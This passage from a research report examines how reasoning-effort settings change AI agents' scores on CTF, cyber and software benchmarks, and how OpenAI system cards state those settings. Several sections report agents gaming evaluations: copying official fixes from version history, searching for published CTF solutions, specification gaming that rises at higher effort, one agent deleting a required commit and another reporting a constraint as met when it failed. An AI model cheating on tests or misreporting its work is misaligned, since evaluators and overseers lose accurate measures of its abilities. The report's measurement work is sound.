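| Benkraouda and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, low to xhigh | up to 58 NYU-CTF challenges, D-CIPHER, $3, 1 attempt | 51.7% to 44.8% | −6.9 | 0.7 |
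| | GPT-5.3 Codex, baseline to highest | same | 24.1% to 34.5% | +10.4 | 1.2 |
| | GPT-5, baseline to highest | same | 36.4% to 43.6% | +7.2 | 0.8 |

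## Why more reasoning helps some runs and hurts others

Higher effort helps an agent when a task depends on a hard deduction, or when extra steps and checks catch a mistake. It hurts when the extra work makes the agent reach a run limit before it finishes. In tests on software tasks, agents at higher effort also look up existing answers more often, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. Almost all the evidence on these mechanisms comes from outside security, so it shows what could happen on CTF challenges but not how often it does.

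### Deeper steps and more steps

The effect of effort is simplest when a model answers in a single response, because more effort only lets it think for longer. Sun and colleagues tested eight models this way on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh, and Kimi K3's rose from 65.7% at low to 90.7% at max.

An agent works over many turns, so it can either think more before each action or take more actions. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in Kimi K3, a model that shows its full reasoning, run with reasoning off and at low, high and max effort. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, output grew with effort but the number of turns hardly changed, so the model was thinking more between roughly the same actions. On SWE-bench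 Verified, where an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software, the number of turns also rose. Neither benchmark is a cyber test.

In CTF challenges, breaking a cipher may depend on one long derivation, while attacking an unfamiliar web application can take dozens of small probes. In Shi and colleagues' vulnerability-discovery results, most of GLM-5.1's gain with the checker came after it had found the right function. That fits the pattern of one long derivation, but the model could also have made the gain by trying more inputs.

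In the study by Zeng and colleagues, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, but didn't measurably improve at max. Between low and high, 69% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same, and 27% went to tasks that went from failure to success. Between high and max, those shares were 81% and 12%. An AI judge still rated about two thirds of the reasoning at max as useful work, so much of the extra thinking was relevant to the task but didn't change the result.

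### More checking and a longer history

Agents at higher effort also check their own work more. Sun and colleagues counted the steps in which an agent planned a check, ran one or compared a result with what it expected. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 steps between its lowest and highest effort levels on tasks it passed at both, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The extra checks didn't change the outcome in either group.

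Checking helps only if the agent checks what the grader will check. In a Terminal-Bench DNA design task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its answer met a numerical constraint, but the answer failed the grader's test for it. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive data from a code repository. At max effort it checked more than at the lower level, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the grader required it to keep. The lower-effort run kept the commit and passed.

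A CTF agent has a better check, because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. But the flag doesn't verify the steps before it, so an agent that misjudges whether an exploit has worked can spend many turns confirming the wrong theory.

Each extra turn also lengthens the input to every later turn, because the harness resends the run's history with each request. If every turn adds about *c* tokens to the history, the model processes roughly *cn*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens over a run of *n* turns, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the total.

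GPT-5.6 Sol's input costs on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, follow this formula closely. On tasks it solved at every effort level, its average number of turns rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. The formula predicts 3.6 times as much input, and input charges rose by a factor of 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. The match is partly luck, because vendors charge less for stored input and turns vary in length. Input could grow as fast or faster for CTF agents, since a disassembly listing or a network scan can add thousands of tokens to the history in one turn.

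Repeated and padded text in an agent's reasoning seems to do little harm to its decisions. Zeng and colleagues deleted such text from Kimi K3's reasoning as the model worked, removing 41% of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified. The success rate was 89.5%, compared with 89.0% when nothing was deleted. Deleting all the reasoning lowered it to 73.0%. The main danger of a long history is probably that it uses up money, time and tokens.

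### Eight models at every effort level

Sun and colleagues published the broadest comparison of effort levels in October 2026. It covers four benchmarks, none about security: the mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and a sample of 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They changed only the effort level for each model, with a single run per agentic task, and left out the max level for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its cost.

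The table gives the share of Terminal-Bench tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% (xhigh) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% (xhigh) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% (xhigh) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% (xhigh) |
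| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | – | – | 71.9% | 71.9% (max) |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% (max) |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | – | 80.9% | 73.0% (max) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | – | 64.0% | 69.7% (max) |

Higher effort usually raised the score, but each of the eight models also failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, losing eight and gaining five. That difference could easily be due to chance (McNemar's test, z = 0.8), so it isn't evidence that xhigh is worse for Sol.

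Even over repeated runs, a model can fail tasks at higher effort that it passed at lower effort. Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one lower-effort run passed and all four higher-effort runs failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh. They report that such reversals occur about as often as would be expected by chance.

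Even with four runs at each effort level, chance can easily make a task look solvable only at lower effort. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task in any run, at either level. It will solve the task at least once in four lower-effort runs 76% of the time, and fail all four higher-effort runs 24% of the time. It will therefore solve the task only at lower effort about 18% of the time, even though effort makes no difference.

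Turning reasoning off had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 5 solved as many Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking off as at xhigh, and far more than at low. But some models took longer and more expensive routes without reasoning. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 turns at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.58 times as much. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect in Kimi K3, which wrote about 12 times as many tokens in replies and tool calls with reasoning off as at low effort on SWE-bench Verified and the retail part of τ²-bench. With reasoning off, a model may do the same work in its visible output or proceed by trial and error.

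Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model could choose its own effort level after reading the task, but its choices were no more reliable than random ones. Starting at the lowest level and rerunning only the failures at the highest worked better. Compared with always using xhigh, this raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, trying Sol at low and then at xhigh solved 76.8% of tasks for $3.80 each, while up to two attempts at xhigh solved 79.9% for $6.04. The method suits CTFs, where the tester can use the flag to see which attempts failed, but it produces a score for up to two attempts, not a pass@1 score, which is the chance of solving a challenge in one attempt.

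### Run limits

A run limit can make a model solve fewer challenges at higher effort, even if it would solve more without the limit. In a made-up example, a model attempts ten CTF challenges. At low effort, it can solve six of them, after 40,000, 60,000, 90,000, 120,000, 150,000 and 180,000 tokens. At high effort, each of those six takes three times as many tokens, but the model can also solve two new ones, after 240,000 and 600,000 tokens. The number it solves at each level depends on the limit the tester sets.

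| Token limit per attempt | Solved at low effort | Solved at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 6 | 6 |
| 700,000 | 6 | 8 |

At the lowest token limit, high effort gains one challenge but loses three that the model could have solved with more tokens. A tester who saw only the first row would conclude that high effort makes the model worse at hacking. The last row, for the same model, supports the opposite conclusion.

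The largest real drop of this kind comes from a non-cyber test. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 computer-use tasks in which other agents had supplied false or outdated information. The standard limit was 20 steps, and the reference solutions took about ten on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of the tasks at low effort, 3.2% at medium and 3.0% at high. At high effort, it ran out of steps on 89.2% of the tasks.

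A step limit doesn't count tokens, so long thinking can't use it up directly. Lai and colleagues describe the model as stuck in loops, thinking at length and repeating tool calls instead of completing the task. Reasoning made up 90.5% of its tokens, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 5, which reached the step limit on only 0.5% of tasks.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the ten models that Lai and colleagues tested at low, medium and high effort. The other nine models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +7.0 points from low to high. But the step limit affected more than one model. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps and 29.2% with 40.

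More thinking can also save steps. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, tested whether agents could work out what commands with meaningless names do. In one version, some of the names changed meaning between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 reached the limit of 100 actions per task in eight of 20 episodes at low effort, one at medium and none at high. It completed all five tasks in 60% of episodes at low effort and 100% at high.

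Low effort also used the most output tokens per solved task there, 13,274 compared with 11,652 at high effort. When the model thought more, it made fewer repeat calls to commands it had already explored. This was another non-cyber test, but a hacker probing an undocumented service faces a similar problem.

Thinking more can also make an agent too cautious when delay hurts its chances. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes an exploratory test in a social game where GPT-5-mini played an impostor trying to eliminate the other players. At high effort, it kept putting off its attacks until there would be no witnesses, which gave its opponents time to finish their missions, and its win rate fell from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. A CTF agent with a time limit could lose in the same way by studying a target for too long before attacking it.

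Security tests provide direct evidence that run limits can hold scores down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular gave agents up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns on their private cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The study varied the budget but not the effort level, so it doesn't show which effort level would gain most from a larger budget.

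In the CTF study by Benkraouda and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse at higher effort. This may also be due to the $3 limit per challenge, or to chance.

Sun and colleagues applied a similar limit in their software results, where a SWE-Bench Pro task counted as a failure if the agent spent more than $5, even if it passed. Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task, so Sol may have run out of time on some of the tasks it lost at xhigh.

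### Looking up the answer

Higher effort can raise a score by making an agent more likely to find an existing solution. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's version history, which could include the developers' fix for the bug. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of 44 tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

In one case, the xhigh run had already done the same work as a run with reasoning off when it searched the history, found the official fix and copied it over its own file. It then ran the tests that came with the fix and confirmed that the two files were identical. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run cost about five times as much. The search seems to extend the heavier checking done at high effort, using the official fix as the reference.

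To measure how much this helped, Sun and colleagues removed the version history and blocked most network access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the attempts failed. The table compares each model's scores at its lowest reasoning level and the highest level tested, in the original and corrected environments.

| Model | Levels | Original environment | Change in points | Corrected environment | Change in points |
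|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low to xhigh | 38.6% to 84.1% | +45.5 | 47.7% to 56.8% | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low to xhigh | 56.8% to 72.7% | +15.9 | 50.0% to 61.4% | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low to xhigh | 61.4% to 77.3% | +15.9 | 59.1% to 59.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low to xhigh | 54.5% to 79.5% | +25.0 | 56.8% to 50.0% | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | high to max | 65.9% to 70.5% | +4.5 | 54.5% to 43.2% | −11.4 |
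| Inkling | low to max | 18.2% to 65.9% | +47.7 | 25.0% to 54.5% | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | low to max | 65.9% to 93.2% | +27.3 | 54.5% to 70.5% | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low to max | 59.1% to 84.1% | +25.0 | 54.5% to 72.7% | +18.2 |

The gain from higher effort shrank for every model once the models could no longer access the answers, falling from 26 points to 8 on average. Each figure comes from a single run of 44 tasks, so the numbers for individual models are imprecise. The network restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate research. Even so, a tester using the original environment would have greatly overestimated how much higher effort improves these models' ability to fix bugs.

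Public CTF challenges have the same weakness, because players publish their solutions after a competition. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often agents take advantage of this. They gave 22 models web search and ran them on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Without an instruction not to cheat, the models cheated in 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%), mostly by searching for published solutions. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, but only two without cheating.

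Agents could have solved some of those challenges without cheating. When a strongly worded prompt said that cheating would mean automatic failure, passes involving cheating fell from 78 to 11, but total passes fell only from 210 to 185. Passes without cheating rose from 132 to 174. The 37.1% figure is therefore the share of passes that are suspect, and it overstates the share that depended on cheating.

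Agents cheat on security tasks, but no published study appears to have measured whether they cheat more on CTFs at higher effort levels. Kouremetis and colleagues compared prompts and models. *CTFusion* (2026) compared agents with and without web access on NYU-CTF. The agent with web access solved 24.1% of the challenges, compared with 12.6% for the one without, and the logs contained 71 cheating attempts. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

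The closest evidence on that question comes from outside security. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one setting, the instructions for one of the model's tasks were missing, and it could pass by making up an answer. All six models compared at low and high effort exploited the settings more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three.

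The pattern had exceptions. Each model exploited at least one setting less at higher effort, and the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest overall rates with reasoning off. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that more thinking could help a model plan an exploit or give it time to reconsider one. Which effect is stronger on CTFs may depend on how easily the agent can find a published solution and whether its instructions forbid using one.

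## Which published results state the setting

Through April 2026, OpenAI published its main cyber results as single scores and stated the number of attempts but not the effort level. In July it began plotting scores across effort levels, and in August it announced that it runs capability tests at maximum effort. OpenAI also summarises cyber tests of its models by outside organisations, but it gives the effort level for only one of eight sets of these tests.

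### How the sample was chosen

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The sample consists of six from OpenAI: the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the GPT-5.6 card, its supplement *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI repeated several tests from one card to the next, so changes in its reporting are easy to see. The cards also summarise the eight sets of outside tests.

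The sample supports conclusions about OpenAI and about how OpenAI presents other organisations' results. It leaves out the older o1 and o3 cards, all of Anthropic's and Google's cards, the research group Palisade's CTF report on GPT-5, the testers' own full reports, and the ExploitBench, CyberGym, Vals and BB Arena leaderboards. It therefore can't show whether those sources state their settings.

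For each set of tests, the table lists the effort level or thinking budget, the run limit, the number of attempts and the tokens the model used. "Partly stated" means the text gives the value for some tests, or describes it without naming it. "Not found" means neither the cyber section nor the card's general notes on methods give it. The ratings cover only the text, so a level printed only in a chart counts as not found.

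| Tests | Effort level | Run limit | Attempts | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's own tests** | | | | |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | not found | not found | stated: 16 per CTF challenge, 30 per cyber range | not found |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4, March 2026 | not found | not found | stated: 16 per CTF challenge, 3 on CVE-Bench, 16 per range | not found |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | partly stated: "high test-time-compute configurations" on one test | not found | partly stated: as for GPT-5.4, none for the added test | not found |
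| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | partly stated: "different levels of effort" | partly stated: 2 and 6 hours on ExploitGym | partly stated: 3 on CVE-Bench, 5 on ExploitBench, 1 on SEC-Bench Pro, none for CTFs | partly stated: two charts by output tokens |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | stated: "maximum reasoning effort" | not found | partly stated: 3 on CVE-Bench, 16 per range, none for CTFs | not found |
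| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | partly stated: "Ultra reasoning effort" in expert-led tests | partly stated: a token cap on ExploitGym, size not given | partly stated: 5 on ExploitBench, 1 and 4 on SRE-Bench | partly stated: charts by output tokens |
| **Outside tests, as OpenAI summarises them** | | | | |
| Pattern Labs, GPT-5 | not found | stated: 50 turns | partly stated: "multiple times" | not found |
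| Irregular, GPT-5.4 | stated: "xhigh reasoning effort" | stated: 1,000 turns | not found | not found |
| Irregular, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | not found | stated: 50 million tokens, 100 million on ranges | stated: 1 and 5, 10 on ranges | not found |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | not found | not found | partly stated: 10 on ranges | not found |
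| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GPT-5.5 | not found | not found | not found | not found |

### Single scores without a level

In the CTF tests described in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the model had a Linux machine with common security tools, a harness for running commands, and 16 attempts at each of more than 100 challenges. Neither that description nor the note covering all the card's capability tests gives a reasoning-effort level.

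That note does cover verbosity, a separate setting for the length of the model's answers. OpenAI ran every capability test at the highest verbosity it had trained into the model, which was above the "high" setting open to developers, and warned that scores can vary with verbosity. It said the 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified in its launch post came from the default verbosity. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said it ran PaperBench, which asks a model to replicate AI research papers, and SWE-Lancer's software tasks at high reasoning effort. The cyber tests may well have run at high effort too, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the card.

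The missing effort level makes one of GPT-5's cyber results harder to interpret. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish, the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini solved one of five without help, in two of its 30 trials. The larger GPT-5-thinking solved none. OpenAI says this is likely because the larger model typically worked "at a shorter length". If so, a higher effort level might have helped it match the smaller one, but without a stated level or token counts, readers can't judge how far the effort could have been raised.

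The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 present the CTF results in almost the same words. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI did specify medium effort for a test of whether a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It also plotted related results against the length of that reasoning. OpenAI published these plots in April 2026, three months before it published curves for cyber results.

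The GPT-5.5 card also introduced VulnLMP, in which the model searches for new flaws in widely used software over several days. OpenAI ran it with "high test-time-compute configurations". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working rather than during training, so the phrase could mean a high effort level, many parallel lines of work, or both.

The way OpenAI scored its CTFs would have hidden much of any effect of effort. It recorded pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, from 16 attempts at each challenge. The standard formula, for *n* attempts with *c* successes, is

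pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 16 attempts and *k* = 12, one success gives a score of 75%, two give 95%, and five or more give 100%. Suppose a model solves a challenge in two of 16 attempts at low effort and in all 16 at high. Its pass@1 rises from 12.5% to 100%, but its pass@12 rises only from 95% to 100%.

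OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether it used this formula. It says it took pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If that means the best 12 of the 16, a single success would earn full marks and the score would hide even more.

### From single scores to curves

OpenAI changed its reporting with the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, explaining that a curve across effort levels shows what the model can do and "how much effort it takes to get there". A single score can't separate the two. A new model that scores higher than the old one may be more capable at the same amount of thinking, or it may just think for longer. Curves also help buyers compare models in a family, such as the large Sol at low effort and the small Luna at high effort.

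The ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro charts show output tokens, which measure how much the model produced rather than the effort setting the tester requested. These tokens include commands and code as well as thinking.

OpenAI drew the same distinction between requested and realised thinking elsewhere in the card. It held the requested effort fixed when measuring how often Sol reasoned about being graded or monitored at different stages of training, but cautioned that "the model's reasoning length may change over training". OpenAI estimated the card's latency and API cost figures by simulation from its models' behaviour in production, so they don't record what the test runs used.

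The curves in the GPT-5.6 card give more information about effort than the GPT-5 card does, but the GPT-5.6 card doesn't give the number of attempts per CTF challenge. The earlier cards give 16. Sol's score of 96.7% doesn't correspond to a whole number of solves out of 63, since 61 solves would give 96.8%. The August version's 97.06% doesn't either. OpenAI must have averaged over several attempts or left out some challenges, but the card doesn't specify which.

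ExploitGym is one of the better documented tests in the sample. OpenAI reported scores by output tokens and under two time limits, so readers can see whether a model had stopped improving or had run out of time. OpenAI did not state the number of attempts here either.

OpenAI used curves for only some of the results in the card. It ran most of the tests for reasoning about grading at a "single reasoning effort", which it didn't name. The outside testers' results are all single figures.

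### Lowest effort for safety tests, highest for capability tests

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while users of its coding agent Codex kept the July versions. In the accompanying August update, OpenAI said that it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the "lowest reasoning deployment settings" and capability tests at "maximum reasoning effort".

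OpenAI said that most ChatGPT use is at the lowest settings, so safety tests at those settings estimate what most people will experience. It said capability tests are meant to find an upper bound. OpenAI uses the results in its Preparedness Framework, its system for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The framework's thresholds are called High and Critical. An attacker who wanted the most from a model would presumably choose its highest effort level, and a test at low effort could miss a threshold the model had crossed.

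Safety tests run only at the lowest setting could miss problems that appear only when the model thinks for longer. In agentic experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, all six models compared at low and high effort exploited flawed tasks more often at high effort. The pattern may not carry over to OpenAI's August safety tests, since most of them are conversations, but testing only at the lowest setting can't show whether it does.

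OpenAI had used a different method for some of its July tests, rerunning past user conversations with the new model at a mix of effort levels "representative of deployment". This mix includes people who choose high effort in proportion to their numbers, so it gives little weight to rare high-effort use. That could matter if the harm from one such case were severe.

In the same document, OpenAI also describes its capability evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompting, further training or longer runs might produce higher scores. This is compatible with the "upper bound" statement if that statement refers only to effort. Even then, run limits can keep scores lower at maximum effort, and pro mode or sub-agents can add computation beyond that setting.

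The rule doesn't establish how OpenAI tested the older models it used for comparison. On the cyber ranges, the results for GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 match those in the earlier cards scenario by scenario, so OpenAI probably reused them. Those cards give no effort level for the ranges. The August table lists a pass rate of 83.3% for Sol, which has no result for one scenario, and 92.3% for GPT-5.5. On the 12 scenarios that both models attempted, Sol passed only one fewer than GPT-5.5 (10 versus 11), with Sol at maximum effort and GPT-5.5 at an unknown level.

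The cyber results in the August update also come from near-final versions of the two models. OpenAI said it added no new training aimed at cyber skills between those versions and the released ones.

### The best score at any effort

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses a third rule. According to a note under its results, scores are "the maximum at any effort", which can differ from the score at maximum effort. If a model scores 60% at high effort and 57% at max, the August rule gives 57% and the launch post's rule gives 60%.

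Picking the best of several scores also favours lucky runs. If OpenAI tested five levels and effort made no difference to the model's true success rate, the best score would be, on average, 1.16 standard errors above that rate. That is at most about 3.0 points for Astra's 85.4% on the 183 tasks of SEC-Bench Pro, and at most about 1.9 points for its 42.4% on the 869 tasks of ExploitGym. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the model repeats the same tasks at each level and some levels are likely to be better than others. The inflation affects Sol's scores too, so it can't explain much of Astra's lead of 6.3 points on SEC-Bench Pro and 12.1 on ExploitGym.

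The scores in one column may also come from different effort levels. For example, Astra's best ExploitGym result might be from max and its best SEC-Bench Pro result from high. A user who picked one level for all their work might not reproduce every score.

In the system card, OpenAI is more specific about some tests, reporting that Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench "even at the lowest reasoning effort tested". It doesn't name that level, but this matters little when every level gives the same score. OpenAI also warns that familiarity with old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

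OpenAI described the tests in which Astra looked for new flaws much more fully. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at Ultra effort, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. It took 29 hours to break into one build of a browser, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. The main details missing are the number of attempts and the tokens used. "Ultra" probably covers the use of sub-agents as well as the depth of thinking, as it did for GPT-5.6.

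OpenAI reported pass@4 on SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering test, and counted the tokens from all four attempts. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks with about a quarter of the output tokens that Sol used to solve 68.7%, so longer output can't explain Astra's higher score.

By September, models had saturated OpenAI's internal CTF set and CVE-Bench, and OpenAI retired both. The closest replacement for the CTF set is Sandbox Bench, 22 CTF-style challenges in which a model tries to exploit software like that used in OpenAI's own systems. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. This is the newest CTF-style result and one of the least documented, because the text gives neither an effort level nor a number of attempts.

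### Outside testers

Irregular's test of GPT-5.4 is the only outside result reported with an effort level. OpenAI reported that Irregular used xhigh effort and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. Irregular also used compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation, after every 100,000 tokens. With these settings, GPT-5.4 averaged 88% on simulated network attacks, 73% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 48% on evading detection.

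That turn limit is twenty times the 50 turns that Pattern Labs, another security organisation, gave GPT-5 seven months earlier. A comparison of the two models' results would reflect differences in both turn limit and skill.

OpenAI's summaries of Irregular's later tests include relative costs but leave out the effort level, the turn limit and the use of compaction. Irregular found that each success on CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack scenarios, cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. It estimated that Astra's cost per success would be about a third of Sol's if both models had the same price per token. These ratios suggest which model worked more efficiently, but they don't show how much thinking each model used for its score.

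AISI's results lost detail in the same way. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported AISI's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on ranges. AISI observed that performance was still rising at those limits, so the scores depend on them. Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card gave AISI's scores for Sol without stating a token limit. CAISI, a US government body, also tested GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5.5 card describes CAISI's findings without giving scores.

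OpenAI, rather than the testers, may have left these settings out. AISI's study of inference scaling, for instance, reported its token and turn limits. A reader with only the system card can't tell whether the tester failed to record a setting or OpenAI cut it for length.

### The same model with different scores

Several models have more than one published score on what appears to be the same test. In the first three rows below, the July figures are OpenAI's launch scores as copied by Penligent, without an effort level, and the September figures come from OpenAI's launch post for Astra.

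| Model and test | Earlier score | Later score | Differences stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 73.5% (July) | 78.5% (September) | new scoring rule and infrastructure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitGym | 33.7% (July) | 30.3% (September) | fully offline runs, a token cap in place of time caps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% (July) | 79.1% (September) | new grader |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular's FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 (July) | 34 of 226 (September) | number of challenges |
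| GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular's evasion challenges | 56% (July) | 51% (September) | none |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's expert-level tasks | 66.7% in one attempt, 90.5% in five (April) | 85.0%, attempts not stated (July) | none |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's 32-step network attack | 1 of 10 (April) | 2 of 10 (July) | none |

Sol's scores on OpenAI's three benchmarks moved by between 3.4 and 7.9 points in two months, about as much as many of the effort settings moved scores in the published experiments. OpenAI explained the changes to each test. On ExploitBench, for example, a single attempt that achieves arbitrary code execution now earns full credit for that vulnerability. On SEC-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public grader was misjudging some answers and added an agent to check them. OpenAI also noted that comparison scores may come from later versions of a model. These explanations don't show how much of each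 change was due to effort, because the July figures are not labeled with an effort level.

The outside results are harder to interpret. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests agents on finding and exploiting new flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 15 more challenges in September than in July, but it was also given 29 more, which could account for the whole gain. The September figure for the evasion challenges comes from Irregular's report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The five-point drop on those challenges might reflect a different setting, different challenges or ordinary variation between runs.

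The July figure for GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert-level tasks is given without the number of attempts, so it is unclear how the model's score changed. If the figure is pass@1, the score rose 18.3 points without a new release. If it is pass@5, the score fell 5.5 points, which would be consistent with no change because each figure has a stated margin of 11.6 points or more.

### Levels in the names of leaderboard entries

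Some publishers attach the effort level to the model's name. *Beyond Success Rate* listed GPT-5.5 at default effort and at high effort as separate entries, and Pu and colleagues put "XHigh" and "Medium" next to the two models in their kernel study. Such a label stays with the score when somebody copies the table, whereas a note on methods can be left out, as it was in Penligent's copy of OpenAI's launch scores.

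A label gives only the setting the tester requested, which can differ from what the model did, as in the robotics experiments by Chen and colleagues. The label "default" is even less informative because vendors change their defaults.

Separate entries also give a model listed at five levels five chances to take the top place with a lucky run. OpenAI's "maximum at any effort" has the same selection effect, but here the reader can see the other four scores.

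### Who states the level, and why others may not

OpenAI's own reporting has improved. None of its first three cards in the sample gives a named effort level for a cyber test, while all three documents since July give at least some information about effort. The summaries of outside tests show no such trend. The only one that gives an effort level dates from March 2026, and the three sets of results published since July give none.

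Wang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Benkraouda and colleagues all named their settings and at least one run limit. Academic papers therefore seem to report settings better, but the comparison isn't fair because these researchers set out to compare effort levels and could hardly leave them out. Papers in which effort is a background detail may be no more open than OpenAI was in 2025. Even Shi and colleagues produced their main results at a default level, and it is unclear how much thinking that level involves.

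OpenAI gives no reason in any of its six documents for leaving out an effort level. The closest it comes is the caveat that all its capability scores are lower bounds. If a model passes the danger threshold on a lower-bound score, the exact setting doesn't affect the decision. But if a model falls short, the setting matters, because the model might have reached the threshold with more effort. A stated level would therefore have been most useful in the GPT-5 card, because OpenAI judged that GPT-5 did not reach the High threshold for cyber risk.

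A technical explanation is also possible. OpenAI runs many of its tests in a research environment, on model versions the public can't yet use, and the settings there may not match the public ones. The GPT-5 tests, for example, used a verbosity value that developers couldn't select. OpenAI described that value in relation to the public scale, and it could do the same for effort.

For the expert-led tests of Astra, OpenAI withheld the product names, detailed configurations and workings of the exploits to protect unpatched systems, but it published the effort level, the harness and the number of sub-agents. Security therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle to stating the setting.

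## What makes a comparison between models fair

No single way of matching effort settings is fair for every purpose. Two models can swap places in a ranking depending on whether a tester gives them the same effort label, number of tokens or amount of money. A ranking therefore needs to state both the settings and the rule used to match them. When the settings are missing, a large gap between two models usually still reflects more than a difference in effort, but a gap of a few points may not.

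### Five ways to match two models

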